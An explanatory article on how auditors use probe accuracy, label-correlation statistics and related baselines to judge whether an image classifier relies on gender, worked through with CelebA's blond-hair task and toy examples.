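# Probe accuracy and label correlation as evidence that a model relies on a sensitive attribute

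## What the two measurements are and what they are meant to show

Auditors measure probe accuracy and label correlation when they suspect that a neural network uses a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, race or age, to predict something else. Probe accuracy is how well a small classifier can guess the attribute from the numbers inside the network. Label correlation is how strongly the attribute is associated with what the network learned to predict. If both are high, the auditor has some grounds for suspicion. The main difficulty is getting from evidence that the network contains information about the attribute to the conclusion that it uses that information.

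Probing comes largely from research on language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015 work on word embeddings, in which researchers wanted to know what grammatical information the vectors contained but could not read it directly. Computer vision had a version by 2016. Label correlation is an ordinary statistic that can be calculated without a neural network.

### A running case: blond hair and gender

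*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of ten thousand celebrities. A labelling company marked every photograph for forty attributes, including Blond Hair, Eyeglasses and Male. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used CelebA to train a network to recognise blond hair and test whether it relies on gender, a test that many later papers repeat.

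Here, Blond Hair is the *label*, which the network learns to predict, and Male is the *attribute*, the property the network is suspected of relying on. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) notes that only 6% of the blond celebrities are men, so gender helps predict hair colour in this dataset. Gender doesn't determine hair colour, though, and the link could be weaker or absent in another collection of photographs. A feature that correlates with the label in the training data without determining it is called a *spurious feature*.

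Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention IoU* that CelebA's Male annotation forces people's presentation into two categories, that it assumes presentation matches identity, and that the standard behind it is unclear. The annotation is also a composite of simpler cues, including beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, 2026). For a network trained on CelebA, "gender" means whatever mixture of such cues predicts the annotators' label.

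An image network for this task has two parts. The *backbone* takes a photograph $x$ and computes a list of numbers, the *representation* (or embedding) $z$. In a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, the list has 512 entries. The *head* turns the list into a prediction, usually by a weighted sum:

$$z = b(x), \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot z + c,$$

with "blond" as the answer when the score is above zero. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts backbone and head together so that the average error over the training photographs becomes as small as possible. Each photograph counts the same, which means that the 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training photographs make up less than 1% of what training tries to get right.

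A *probe* is a second small classifier that the auditor adds after the model has been trained. The auditor freezes the backbone, runs photographs through it, and trains the probe to predict Male from the resulting representations, without using the head. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) did this with a ResNet-18 that had learned Blond Hair by ordinary training, without gender annotations. The linear probe predicted Male correctly on 93.2% of test photographs. Always answering "not Male" would be correct on about 61%, according to the test-set counts in *ExMap* (2024).

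### The inference at full strength

The best argument for combining the two measurements starts from the similarity between a linear probe and a linear head, which both compute a weighted sum of the same numbers. If the probe finds weights that recover gender, the head could add those weights to the ones it already uses for hair. So a high probe score on the head's input means that the attribute is available to the head.

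Because gender is correlated with the "blond" label in CelebA, lowering the "blond" score whenever a face looks male reduces the average error, as long as the hair cue alone leaves some error to remove. The photographs on which the gender cue fails are too few to outweigh those on which it works. Ordinary training minimises the average error and has no term that penalises using one cue rather than another, so we should expect the network to use the gender cue if it is available.

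A correlated label can also shape the backbone. Zhang and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each class of digit usually had its own colour. The representations depended mainly on the digit when this correlation was weak, but heavily on colour when it was strong, although the training task was only to recognise digits. A high probe score might therefore partly reflect the spurious correlation. It might also have a different cause, since Liu and colleagues found units that tracked gender and race in a network trained only to tell individual people apart, with no attribute labels. The probe score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

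Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) come closest to a published theory in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They argue that a network's use of a feature depends on the feature's predictivity and availability. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label (in their synthetic data, the probability that the feature's sign matches the label's). *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) similarly propose that a language model's use of a feature should depend on the feature's extractability and the evidence in the training data.

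The auditor's inference differs somewhat from both proposals. Hermann and colleagues treat availability as a property of the input, such as how many pixels an object covers. Lovering and colleagues measure extractability before the network learns the task, and always relative to a competing feature. An auditor who probes a finished network for gender alone has no measurement from before the network learned the task, and hasn't measured how easily the hair feature can be extracted from the same representation. The second omission seems more serious, because a gender cue that is easy to extract matters less if the hair cue is even easier to extract and leaves almost no error.

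### Two practices that share the idea

In one practice, labeled (a) here, the auditor probes for the sensitive attribute and measures that attribute's correlation with the task label. In the running case, the auditor uses a Male probe on the frozen backbone and measures the correlation between Male and Blond Hair. The inference above belongs entirely to this practice.

In practice (b) the auditor probes for many attributes and compares each score with *that attribute's* correlation with gender. Deng and colleagues also did this, on the same hair-colour networks. They trained probes for twelve attributes, whose absolute correlations with Male range from 0.013 (Narrow Eyes) through 0.789 (Wearing Lipstick) to 1 (Male itself). If the scores rose with the correlations, one might conclude that gender organises much of the representation. In the network with ordinary training, they hardly rose.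 The probe scored 85.3% on Narrow Eyes, 74.7% on an open mouth (correlation 0.100) and 89.2% on lipstick, and the rank correlation over all twelve was 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Raw scores are also hard to compare, since a probe for a rare attribute can score well by always predicting "no". Deng and colleagues, however, mainly wanted to see whether a training correction aimed at Male also damaged other attributes.

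Serianni and colleagues ran a close variant of (b), using attention maps instead of probes as the internal score. These maps mark the regions of a photograph that most affect a prediction. The researchers compared the map for each of the forty attributes with the map for Male. Overlap with the Male map generally rose with an attribute's correlation with Male, but there were exceptions in both directions. Blond hair and wavy hair correlate with Male about equally (0.34 and 0.37), but blond hair had the higher overlap (0.72 against 0.65). Eyeglasses had a correlation of only 0.26 and an overlap of 0.86, which the researchers attributed to both predictions drawing on the area around the eyes. When they trained on photographs in which everyone wore glasses, the Male prediction drew mainly on the mouth.

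The two practices are easy to confuse because each puts an internal score next to a correlation coefficient. The coefficient in (a) measures how much training could gain from using gender, while the one in (b) measures how strongly some other attribute correlates with gender and need not involve the task label. A table of type (b) can describe how a backbone arranges information about faces, but by itself it gives no information about what the hair-colour head does with gender.

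### Four quantities

Discussions of biased networks often run together four things that an auditor has to measure in different ways.

| Quantity | In the running case | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | Few blond celebrities are men | Annotations only, no network |
| Encoding | A probe predicts Male from the representation better than a stated baseline | The backbone and the Male annotations, no head |
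| Reliance (use) | The hair prediction would change if the gender signal changed and all else stayed the same | The whole network, and a way to change the signal |
| Performance gap | The network makes more errors on blond men than on other people | The network's predictions and both sets of annotations |

The oldest criticism of probes is that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it. Belinkov observes that the auditor trains the probe separately from the original network, and that the probe's score does not involve the original task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use what a probe finds in an early layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that how well probes can read information may not match how much it affects the answer, using image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count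 very well from the vectors that stand for the objects, yet swapping in the corresponding vectors from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer although probes could recover little about the count from those vectors, so a low probe score does not show that a model ignores an attribute.

Reliance isn't always a mistake by the standard of the training data. Hermann and colleagues note that when a spurious feature and a genuine one are correlated, even the statistically best classifier uses the spurious one to some degree. They therefore count only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias. Recent work also uses "reliance" in a second sense. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, says that a model relies on age and sex if deleting them from the representation makes a *retrained* disease classifier less accurate. Reliance in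 this sense is a property of the representation and the dataset, and doesn't depend on the network's original head.

Performance gaps come with a standard measure. Cross the label with the attribute, which for CelebA gives four groups (blond women, blond men, and women and men with other hair), compute the accuracy in each and keep the lowest:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(y,a)} \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{label } y, \text{ attribute } a).$$

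Sagawa and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training classified 94.8% of CelebA test photographs correctly on average and 41.1% in the worst group. This gap may well reflect reliance on gender, but the same network was 99.9% accurate on the worst group's *training* photographs, so the low test accuracy is partly a failure to generalize from a small number of examples.

A group can also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the attribute's own signal. Serianni and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes land birds from water birds. If photographers tend to catch land birds over water in mid-flight, those birds will be small in the picture, and the network may do badly on them even if it relies only on the bird. Blond men could similarly be harder to classify if less of their hair is visible. According to Sharma, earlier audits of medical imaging models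 measured either the encoding of demographic information or differences in performance between groups, and did not test whether the disease prediction used that information.

### Two heads on one representation

A toy network can show precisely how encoding an attribute differs from relying on it. Its representation has two numbers, a hair feature $h$ and a gender feature $g$. Blond hair gives $h = 0.8$ and dark hair gives $h = -1.5$, while a woman's face gives $g = 1$ and a man's gives $g = -1$. Head A has weights (1, 0) and head B has weights (1, 1). A positive score from either head means "blond".

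| Face | $(h, g)$ | Head A: $h$ | Head B: $h + g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Blond man | (0.8, −1) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Dark-haired woman | (−1.5, 1) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Dark-haired man | (−1.5, −1) | −1.5 | −2.5 |

A gender probe with weights (0, 1) classifies every face correctly with either head. The correlation between gender and hair colour is also the same for both networks, because it is calculated from the annotations. Neither measurement depends on the head, so even a better probe could not distinguish the two networks.

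Changing $g$ distinguishes the two heads. Setting the blond man's $g$ to 1 without changing his hair leaves head A's score at 0.8 but raises head B's from −0.2 to 1.8, which flips head B's answer to "blond". On dark-haired faces, changing $g$ also moves head B's score by 2 but never flips the answer, so an auditor who tried only those faces and counted changed answers would miss the reliance. Worst-group accuracy is 100% for head A and 0% for head B. Their average accuracy would differ little with the groups in CelebA's training proportions, since head B would still be right about 99.1% of the time.

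Trained networks can come close to this pattern. Two of the networks that Deng and colleagues examined have Male probe scores within a point of each other, but their worst-group accuracies differ by about forty points. Trained networks are also more complicated than the toy example, which assumes that the backbone computes $h$ from hair alone. If jaw shape also affected $h$ in a real backbone, a head with weights (1, 0) would rely on gender too, through $h$, and the head's weights would not show it.

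## Measuring how strongly the attribute goes with the label

The usual statistics for the link between gender and hair colour give very different impressions of the same counts. For CelebA's training set, Sagawa and colleagues give the total number of photographs and the number of blond men, and *ExMap* lists the counts for the other three groups.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 1,387 | 22,880 | 24,267 |
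| Other hair | 66,874 | 71,629 | 138,503 |
| Total | 68,261 | 94,509 | 162,770 |

A useful statistic has to allow for the base rate of each group. The small share of men among the blond celebrities means little unless compared with their share of all the photographs, which is 41.9%. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has about 2.25 times as many men as women. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) points out that most objects in COCO therefore correlate with men in a raw count.

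### Phi, the odds ratio and the label-only baseline

Write $n_{11}$ for the number of blond men, $n_{10}$ for blond women, $n_{01}$ for other men and $n_{00}$ for other women. The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} \approx -0.31.$$

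The minus sign means that blond hair goes with being a woman. On a scale from −1 to 1 this looks modest, but phi can't get anywhere near −1 here. That would take a dataset in which every woman is blond and no man is, and CelebA has almost four times as many women as blond people. If $p_y$ is the share of blond people and $p_a$ the share of men, the lowest possible value is

$$\phi_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{p_y\,p_a}{(1-p_y)(1-p_a)}} \approx -0.36,$$

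which CelebA would reach if it had no blond men at all. The observed value is 86% of the way there. An auditor who reports −0.31 without the limit makes a nearly one-sided dataset look mildly skewed.

The *odds ratio* compares the odds of being blond among women with the odds among men:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{n_{10}/n_{00}}{n_{11}/n_{01}} = \frac{22{,}880/71{,}629}{1{,}387/66{,}874} \approx 15.4.$$

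(Women are about twelve times as likely as men to be blond, not fifteen, at 24.2% against 2.0%.) Group sizes don't limit how high the odds ratio can go, and it stays the same if someone discards blond photographs at random. This stability is also a weakness, because if nine in ten of them are discarded, the odds ratio is still 15.4, even though phi shrinks to −0.11 and gender can help with far fewer training examples. The odds ratio also becomes unstable when one group is tiny, and infinite when a group that should contradict the pattern is empty. The section on medical imaging covers research that used odds ratios to predict how far chest X-ray models depend on demographic attributes.

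Two datasets can have similar odds ratios but very different values of phi. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes a set of tweets, half positive and half negative, in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The odds ratio is 16, almost the same as in CelebA, but phi is 0.6, about twice as large.

The third statistic, the *label-only baseline*, is the score from guessing the attribute using only the label. It helps in interpreting probe scores, since a probe might do well on gender only because it has picked up hair colour. For raw accuracy, the best strategy is to guess the more common gender for each hair colour. In CelebA, women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people, so the best guess is always "woman". The baseline is therefore 58%, the same as when hair colour is ignored, so hair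 colour seems to reveal nothing about gender.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on men and the accuracy on women, gives a different answer. Guessing "woman" for blond hair and "man" otherwise is right for 98.0% of men and 24.2% of women, or 61% on average. In general, for a yes-or-no label,

$$\text{balanced baseline} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|P(\text{blond} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{blond} \mid \text{woman})\bigr|.$$

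The baseline in AUROC is also 0.61, because a label with two values allows only one useful cut-off. An auditor should compute the baseline in the same metric as the probe's score. Even then, the baseline shows only how much the label could have helped the probe. A within-class probe, described later, removes that help.

Some researchers prefer mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. *Change is Hard* (2023) divides it by the average uncertainty of the label and the attribute, so that 1 means a perfect link. For the CelebA training counts, the result is about 0.11, which again looks small. The unnormalised version is easier to interpret, because it is the amount by which knowing only the celebrity's gender can reduce cross-entropy (the loss that classifiers usually minimise) when predicting hair colour. The reduction is about 14%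 compared with knowing nothing about the photograph.

None of these statistics measures the availability of either feature. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of bird pictures in which the bird is replaced with pure noise. A network then has to rely on the background, even though the mutual information between label and background hasn't changed.

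### Which data to count

Papers train on different selections from CelebA, so the group counts vary between papers. *HSFM* (2026) uses one set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, and another, CelebA\*, with 5,000 photographs in each of the two common groups and 100 in each of the others. The statistics below are calculated from the group counts.

| Photographs | Phi | Odds ratio | Baseline, raw | Baseline, balanced |
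|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training set | −0.31 | 15.4 | 58% | 61% |
| Standard test set | −0.26 | 10.6 | 61% | 59% |
| Class-balanced training set | −0.48 | 15.7 | 73% | 77% |
| CelebA\* training set | −0.96 | 2,500 | 98% | 98% |
| CelebA\* test set | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Balancing the classes barely changes the odds ratio but raises phi by half and the balanced baseline by sixteen points. The odds ratio is therefore better for comparing the link across datasets with different group sizes. Phi, reported with its limit, is better for describing how much of the label's variation goes with gender in one dataset. Only the baseline is suitable for judging a probe. The Male probe's score of 93.2% on the standard test set is far higher than guessing from hair colour would achieve, but the same score would fall below that baseline on photographs in the proportions of the CelebA\* training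 set. Printing the four counts takes little space and lets readers calculate any of these statistics.

An auditor who wants to know how much gender could have helped a network predict the label during training should measure the correlation between the two in the training data, weighting examples as the training procedure did. Test data can be badly misleading. In the bird dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built, 95% of training water birds appear over water and 95% of training land birds over land, an odds ratio of about 360. They split the backgrounds evenly within each class in the test set, so the correlation there is zero. The background still strongly predicted the label during training, and the network's worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%.

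The label-only baseline, by contrast, should be computed on the photographs the auditor uses to train and test the probe. Deployment data show how often the network will encounter people for whom the cue fails. If the network's training data are unavailable, the auditor can use audit data instead, but that assumes the two are similar. Even the standard CelebA splits differ somewhat, and the test figure is based on only 180 photographs of blond men.

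The choice of reference data can reverse a conclusion. In an experiment with pronouns, *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) measured how much a model exaggerated an existing association with gender. One of its two scores was 0.137 against a uniform reference, 0.037 against Wikipedia and −0.125 against 2016 US labour force figures. The model appeared to exaggerate the association when compared with the first two references and to weaken it when compared with the third.

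### Comparing what the labels reveal with what the network reveals

Many datasets have dozens of labels per picture, so a single phi is not enough. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) seems to be the first systematic comparison of the gender information in a whole set of labels with that in a network's predictions. It used objects in COCO and actions in imSitu. In imSitu, pictures of cooking show women twice as often as men, and earlier networks had predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

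The method trains small networks, or *attackers*, to guess the gender $g_i$ of the person in picture $i$. One attacker sees only the true labels $Y_i$, and its accuracy is the *dataset leakage*. Another sees only the network's output scores $\hat{Y}_i$, and its accuracy is the *model leakage*:

$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(Y_i) = g_i], \qquad \lambda_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f'(\hat{Y}_i) = g_i].$$

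Dataset leakage is effectively the label-only baseline applied to many labels at once. Both attackers are trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A direct comparison would be unfair to the labels, which are always correct while the network makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore flip true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the network's predictions, measured by F1 (a score that combines how many predicted labels are right with how many true ones the network finds). They then train the label attacker on this corrupted version and take the difference:

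$$\Delta = \lambda_M - \lambda_D(\text{F1}).$$

They also built balanced versions of both datasets by discarding pictures until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and women.

| Dataset | True labels | Labels with random errors | Network outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
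| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

In balanced imSitu, gender can be predicted correctly from the labels only 54% of the time, but from the network's outputs 75% of the time. Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but hardly any from the outputs.

The balanced rows are more convincing because the adjustment changes almost nothing there. In the original COCO data, the output attacker scores less than three points higher than the label attacker does on uncorrupted labels, so most of the difference comes from the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that an unbiased network would make random mistakes, but real networks tend to confuse similar things, and those mistakes could preserve more information about gender. The comparison is still uneven in every row because the label attacker is given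 yes-or-no labels and the output attacker is given real-valued scores, which can hold more information.

That mismatch might help explain a conflicting result. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, computed the same kind of difference for nine networks on a balanced version of imSitu and got almost exactly zero for all of them. If their attacker saw only the chosen action instead of a score for every action, it would have missed much of the gender information. The attacker's design is a less likely cause, because Wang and colleagues varied the depth and training data of their own attacker on COCO and their estimates stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%. Tokas and colleagues also object that the difference is absolute, so a rise from 0 to 0.05 counts the same as one from 0.90 to 0.95. They add that it can't separate gender's influence on the predicted action from the action's influence on predicted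 gender.

Even a difference of zero wouldn't show that a network is unbiased. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) notes that zero on a related measure means the predictions are as biased as the labels, which may be very biased.

### Why balanced labels can still leave an incentive

Wang and colleagues attribute their result to unlabelled things in the pictures. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, children often appear in cooking scenes, and children appear more often with women than with men across the dataset. A network that treats children as a sign of cooking will give women higher cooking scores, even though cooking and gender are uncorrelated in the labels.

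Their own experiments give this explanation some support. When they blacked out the box around each person in the original datasets, the outputs still revealed gender 64.0% of the time in COCO and 63.1% in imSitu, and about half of the difference remained. At least that half can't come from faces or clothes, though the shape of the box may have revealed something about gender. Tokas and colleagues trained a network to predict gender on balanced COCO and found that, as they masked more of the person, it relied more on unlabelled objects such as skis and ski poles. This shows that such objects carry information about gender, but not that an object classifier relies on them.

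In the cooking example, the network doesn't rely on gender in the sense used here. If the cook's apparent gender changed and the children stayed, the prediction would be the same. Model leakage is therefore a measure of association, like the correlation in the labels. It also differs from leakage from the representation, which a probe measures, so an imSitu figure of 75% can't be used as a probe score. Elazar and Goldberg measured leakage from the representation on tweets balanced for both sentiment and race, and an attacker could still recover the author's race 64.5% of the time. Since a network computes its outputs from the representation, anything an attacker finds in the outputs must have been in the representation too. But the head may discard some of what the representation contains, so a low figure for outputs wouldn't show that the representation is free of gender.

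Gender can be useful even without any unlabelled objects. Suppose a backbone measures the amount of light-coloured hair in a photograph, and women's hair is longer on average. Blond women score 8, blond men 4, dark-haired women 5 and dark-haired men 1. With equal numbers in each group, phi between gender and hair colour is 0 and the odds ratio is 1. Because dark-haired women score higher than blond men, the best single cut-off classifies only 75% correctly. A head that also uses gender can apply a cut-off of 6.5 for women and 2.5 for men and classify everyone correctly. Gender alone doesn't predict hair colour here, but it helps correct for the difference in hair length, so ordinary training would reward a network for using it.

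Removing the correlation can still help a great deal. Sagawa and colleagues trained a CelebA network while drawing equally from all four groups, which makes the effective correlation zero. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.3%, from 47.8% with ordinary training, and average accuracy was 92.9%. The remaining gap of almost ten points between worst-group and average accuracy might reflect some continued use of gender, but it might also come from showing the network the same 1,387 blond men repeatedly.

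## Training the probe and reading its score

Measuring probe accuracy takes more decisions than measuring label correlation, and each can change the score. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) predicted grammatical gender from language models' representations of Spanish sentences with more than 90% accuracy. When they added copies of the sentences with a noun's gender switched, accuracy fell to about 60%. Much of the original score probably came from other words that tend to occur with one gender.

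### The procedure

An auditor first chooses which layer to probe. To find out what information the classification head could use, the auditor should probe the head's exact input. In a ResNet-18, this is the 512 numbers left after the network averages each final feature map over the whole picture, a step called *pooling*. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, likewise removed the classification head from the language model BERT and probed the single vector that the head had taken as input. An auditor who tries several layers should pick one using validation data, because the best of several noisy test scores is usually too high.

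The backbone has to stay frozen while the probe trains. Otherwise the backbone would start learning gender, and the score would no longer describe the network under audit.

No person should appear in both the training and test data. CelebA has about twenty photographs of each celebrity, so if the auditor splits the photographs at random, nearly every celebrity in the test set also appears in the training set. The probe can then do well by recognising people and recalling their gender. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied the same problem in language, where a probe for parts of speech can succeed partly by memorising individual words. Liu and colleagues split CelebA by celebrity, but an auditor using another dataset may have to create such a split.

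It is also better to train the probe on photographs the backbone has not seen. Sagawa and colleagues' network did far better on the blond men in its training set than on new ones, so its representations of training photographs may differ from those of new photographs. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their Male probe on CelebA's validation set and scoring it on the test set.

For a network with a linear head, the probe should also be linear, usually a logistic regression, for reasons given below. Even a linear probe needs regularisation to stop it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. With 512 inputs, it can perfectly separate almost any 500 photographs, whatever their labels. The auditor usually penalises large weights (weight decay, or an L2 penalty) and chooses the strength of the penalty using a third group of people. For nonlinear probes of parts of speech,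 Hewitt and Liang found that weight decay, fewer training examples or a hidden layer of only 10 units reduced memorisation with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method, did not do so consistently.

Rescaling the representation can also change the result. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) compares untouched, standardised and whitened representations, using hair colour in CelebA as one of its tasks. Whitening removes correlations between the numbers in a representation and gives them all the same variance. A linear probe without a penalty can draw the same boundaries in all three cases, but a penalty changes which ones it learns. An auditor studying the original head should therefore start from the vectors as the head receives them.

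The auditor then repeats the probe with several random seeds and, if possible, with several separately trained backbones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared two layers of ELMo, an early language model. The first layer had higher probe accuracy with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%), and the second had higher accuracy with another (97.48% to 97.38%).

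Training the probe with several seeds doesn't measure the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of people. CelebA's test set has about 20,000 photographs of only about 1,000 celebrities, and a probe that misjudges one photograph of a person will often misjudge the others. A score of 93.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.35 points if the photographs were independent, and about 1.6 points in the extreme case where the probe gets each person's photographs all right or all wrong. An auditor can estimate the actual margin with a bootstrap that resamples people instead of individual photographs.

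### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Raw accuracy depends on how common the attribute is. Suppose a probe is right about 95% of women and 85% of men. Its raw accuracy is 91% on a test set that is 61% women, and 94% on one that is 90% women. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the rates for women and men, is 90% on both, and guessing always gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses balanced accuracy for this reason and also weights the classes equally in training. Comparing probes for attributes that differ in prevalence requires further correction, which the next section covers.

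AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen man above a randomly chosen woman. It doesn't depend on the probe's cut-off, so it is useful when the training and test sets contain different proportions of men. It is also a suitable measure of the gender information a head could use, since a head combines gender with other evidence and has its own cut-off.

Annotation errors limit all three scores. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* notes that CelebA's attribute labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. If 3% of the Male labels were wrong at random, a probe that judged every face correctly would score 97%.

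### Description length

Another weakness is that these scores measure only how well the probe does after training, not how much training it needed. Voita and Titov probed ELMo for parts of speech, then replaced all its weights above the word embeddings with random ones. Accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, so the trained and random versions of ELMo look nearly equivalent.

They propose measuring *description length* instead: the number of bits needed to send all the attribute labels to a receiver who already has the representations. In their *online code*, the sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a way of training it. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels uncompressed, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for an attribute with $K$ values, so one bit each for Male. Both sides train a probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block.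 They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction is cheap and a confident mistake is expensive. For $n$ examples with representations $z_j$ and attributes $a_j$, sent in blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(a_j \mid z_j),$$

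where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. *Compression* compares this with sending every label uncompressed:

$$C = \frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}.$$

Take 1,000 photographs, half of them of men, and two backbones, A and B. The costs here are invented.

| Photographs | Probe trained on | Backbone A | Backbone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
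| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.25 = 150 | 600 × 0.45 = 270 |
| Total | | 350 bits | 600 bits |
| Compression | | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Probes trained on all 1,000 photographs might reach the same accuracy with both backbones. Compression is higher for A because its probe needs fewer examples to reach that accuracy. In this sense, gender is more extractable from A.

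In the ELMo comparison, compression was 58.8 with trained weights and 38.5 with random ones, a much clearer gap than the two-point difference in accuracy. Voita and Titov also found that description length changed little with the seed or the size of the probe. A second code, which explicitly includes the complexity of the probe's weights in the description length, gave similar results. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on increasing amounts of data.

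Compression tends to rise with the size of the dataset, because the early labels, which take the most bits to encode, become a smaller share of the total. Two values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of examples and the same blocks. A rare attribute also compresses well without any help from the representation. If 5% of people have it, predicting a 5% probability for everyone takes an average of 0.29 bits per label, a compression of 3.5. Mendelson and Belinkov avoided this by probing on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If photographs of one person fall into different blocks, the probe can again improve its score by recognising people.

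### Baselines

A probe score means little without something to compare it with. Each baseline below tests a different innocent explanation for a high score.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out if it scores much lower |
|---|---|
| Always guess the more common value | The attribute is simply common or rare |
| Same probe, untrained copy of the network | The architecture passes on enough of the input by itself |
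| Same probe, pretrained network before task training | Earlier training had already made the attribute easy to read |
| Simple classifier on the raw input | The attribute is easy to read from the pixels |
| Same probe, random labels | The probe is memorising, or test data have leaked into training |

An untrained network is often a surprisingly strong baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT with random weights. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), which uses artificial binary inputs, a probe predicted an easy feature from an untrained network with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

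Probes can score as well on random representations as on trained ones, which *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) attributes to overfitting. That may be right for some comparisons, but random weights can also pass on real information about the input, such as how bright or colourful a picture is, and a head could use this information too. So an auditor should compare with the untrained network before claiming that training produced the encoding, but shouldn't subtract the untrained network's score when asking whether gender is available to the head.

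The pretrained baseline matters most when someone claims that training on the task caused the model to encode the attribute. Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed it for whether all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Guessing would give the probe 50% accuracy.

| Network | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|
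| Untrained | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 1.9 |
| Trained on the task | 88.8% | 3.2 |

About 70% of the final probe's advantage over guessing was there before task training. Task training still made the property considerably easier to extract, but the last row alone does not show how much of the advantage was already there and how much training added.

The raw-input baseline might be a classifier trained on pixels or a few simple features. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) trained classifiers to predict gender from isolated features of photographs. On one benchmark drawn from COCO, their accuracy ranged from 51.0% to 76.3%. Objects were the most informative feature overall, while lighting was nearly useless on three of the four benchmarks. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends building the strongest possible classifier from such surface differences, because a weak baseline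 would make the representation look better than it is.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels can test how much a probe is able to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's *control task*, each distinct word has a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was much better at memorising random tags, with 92.8%, but only slightly better on real ones, with 97.3%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points.

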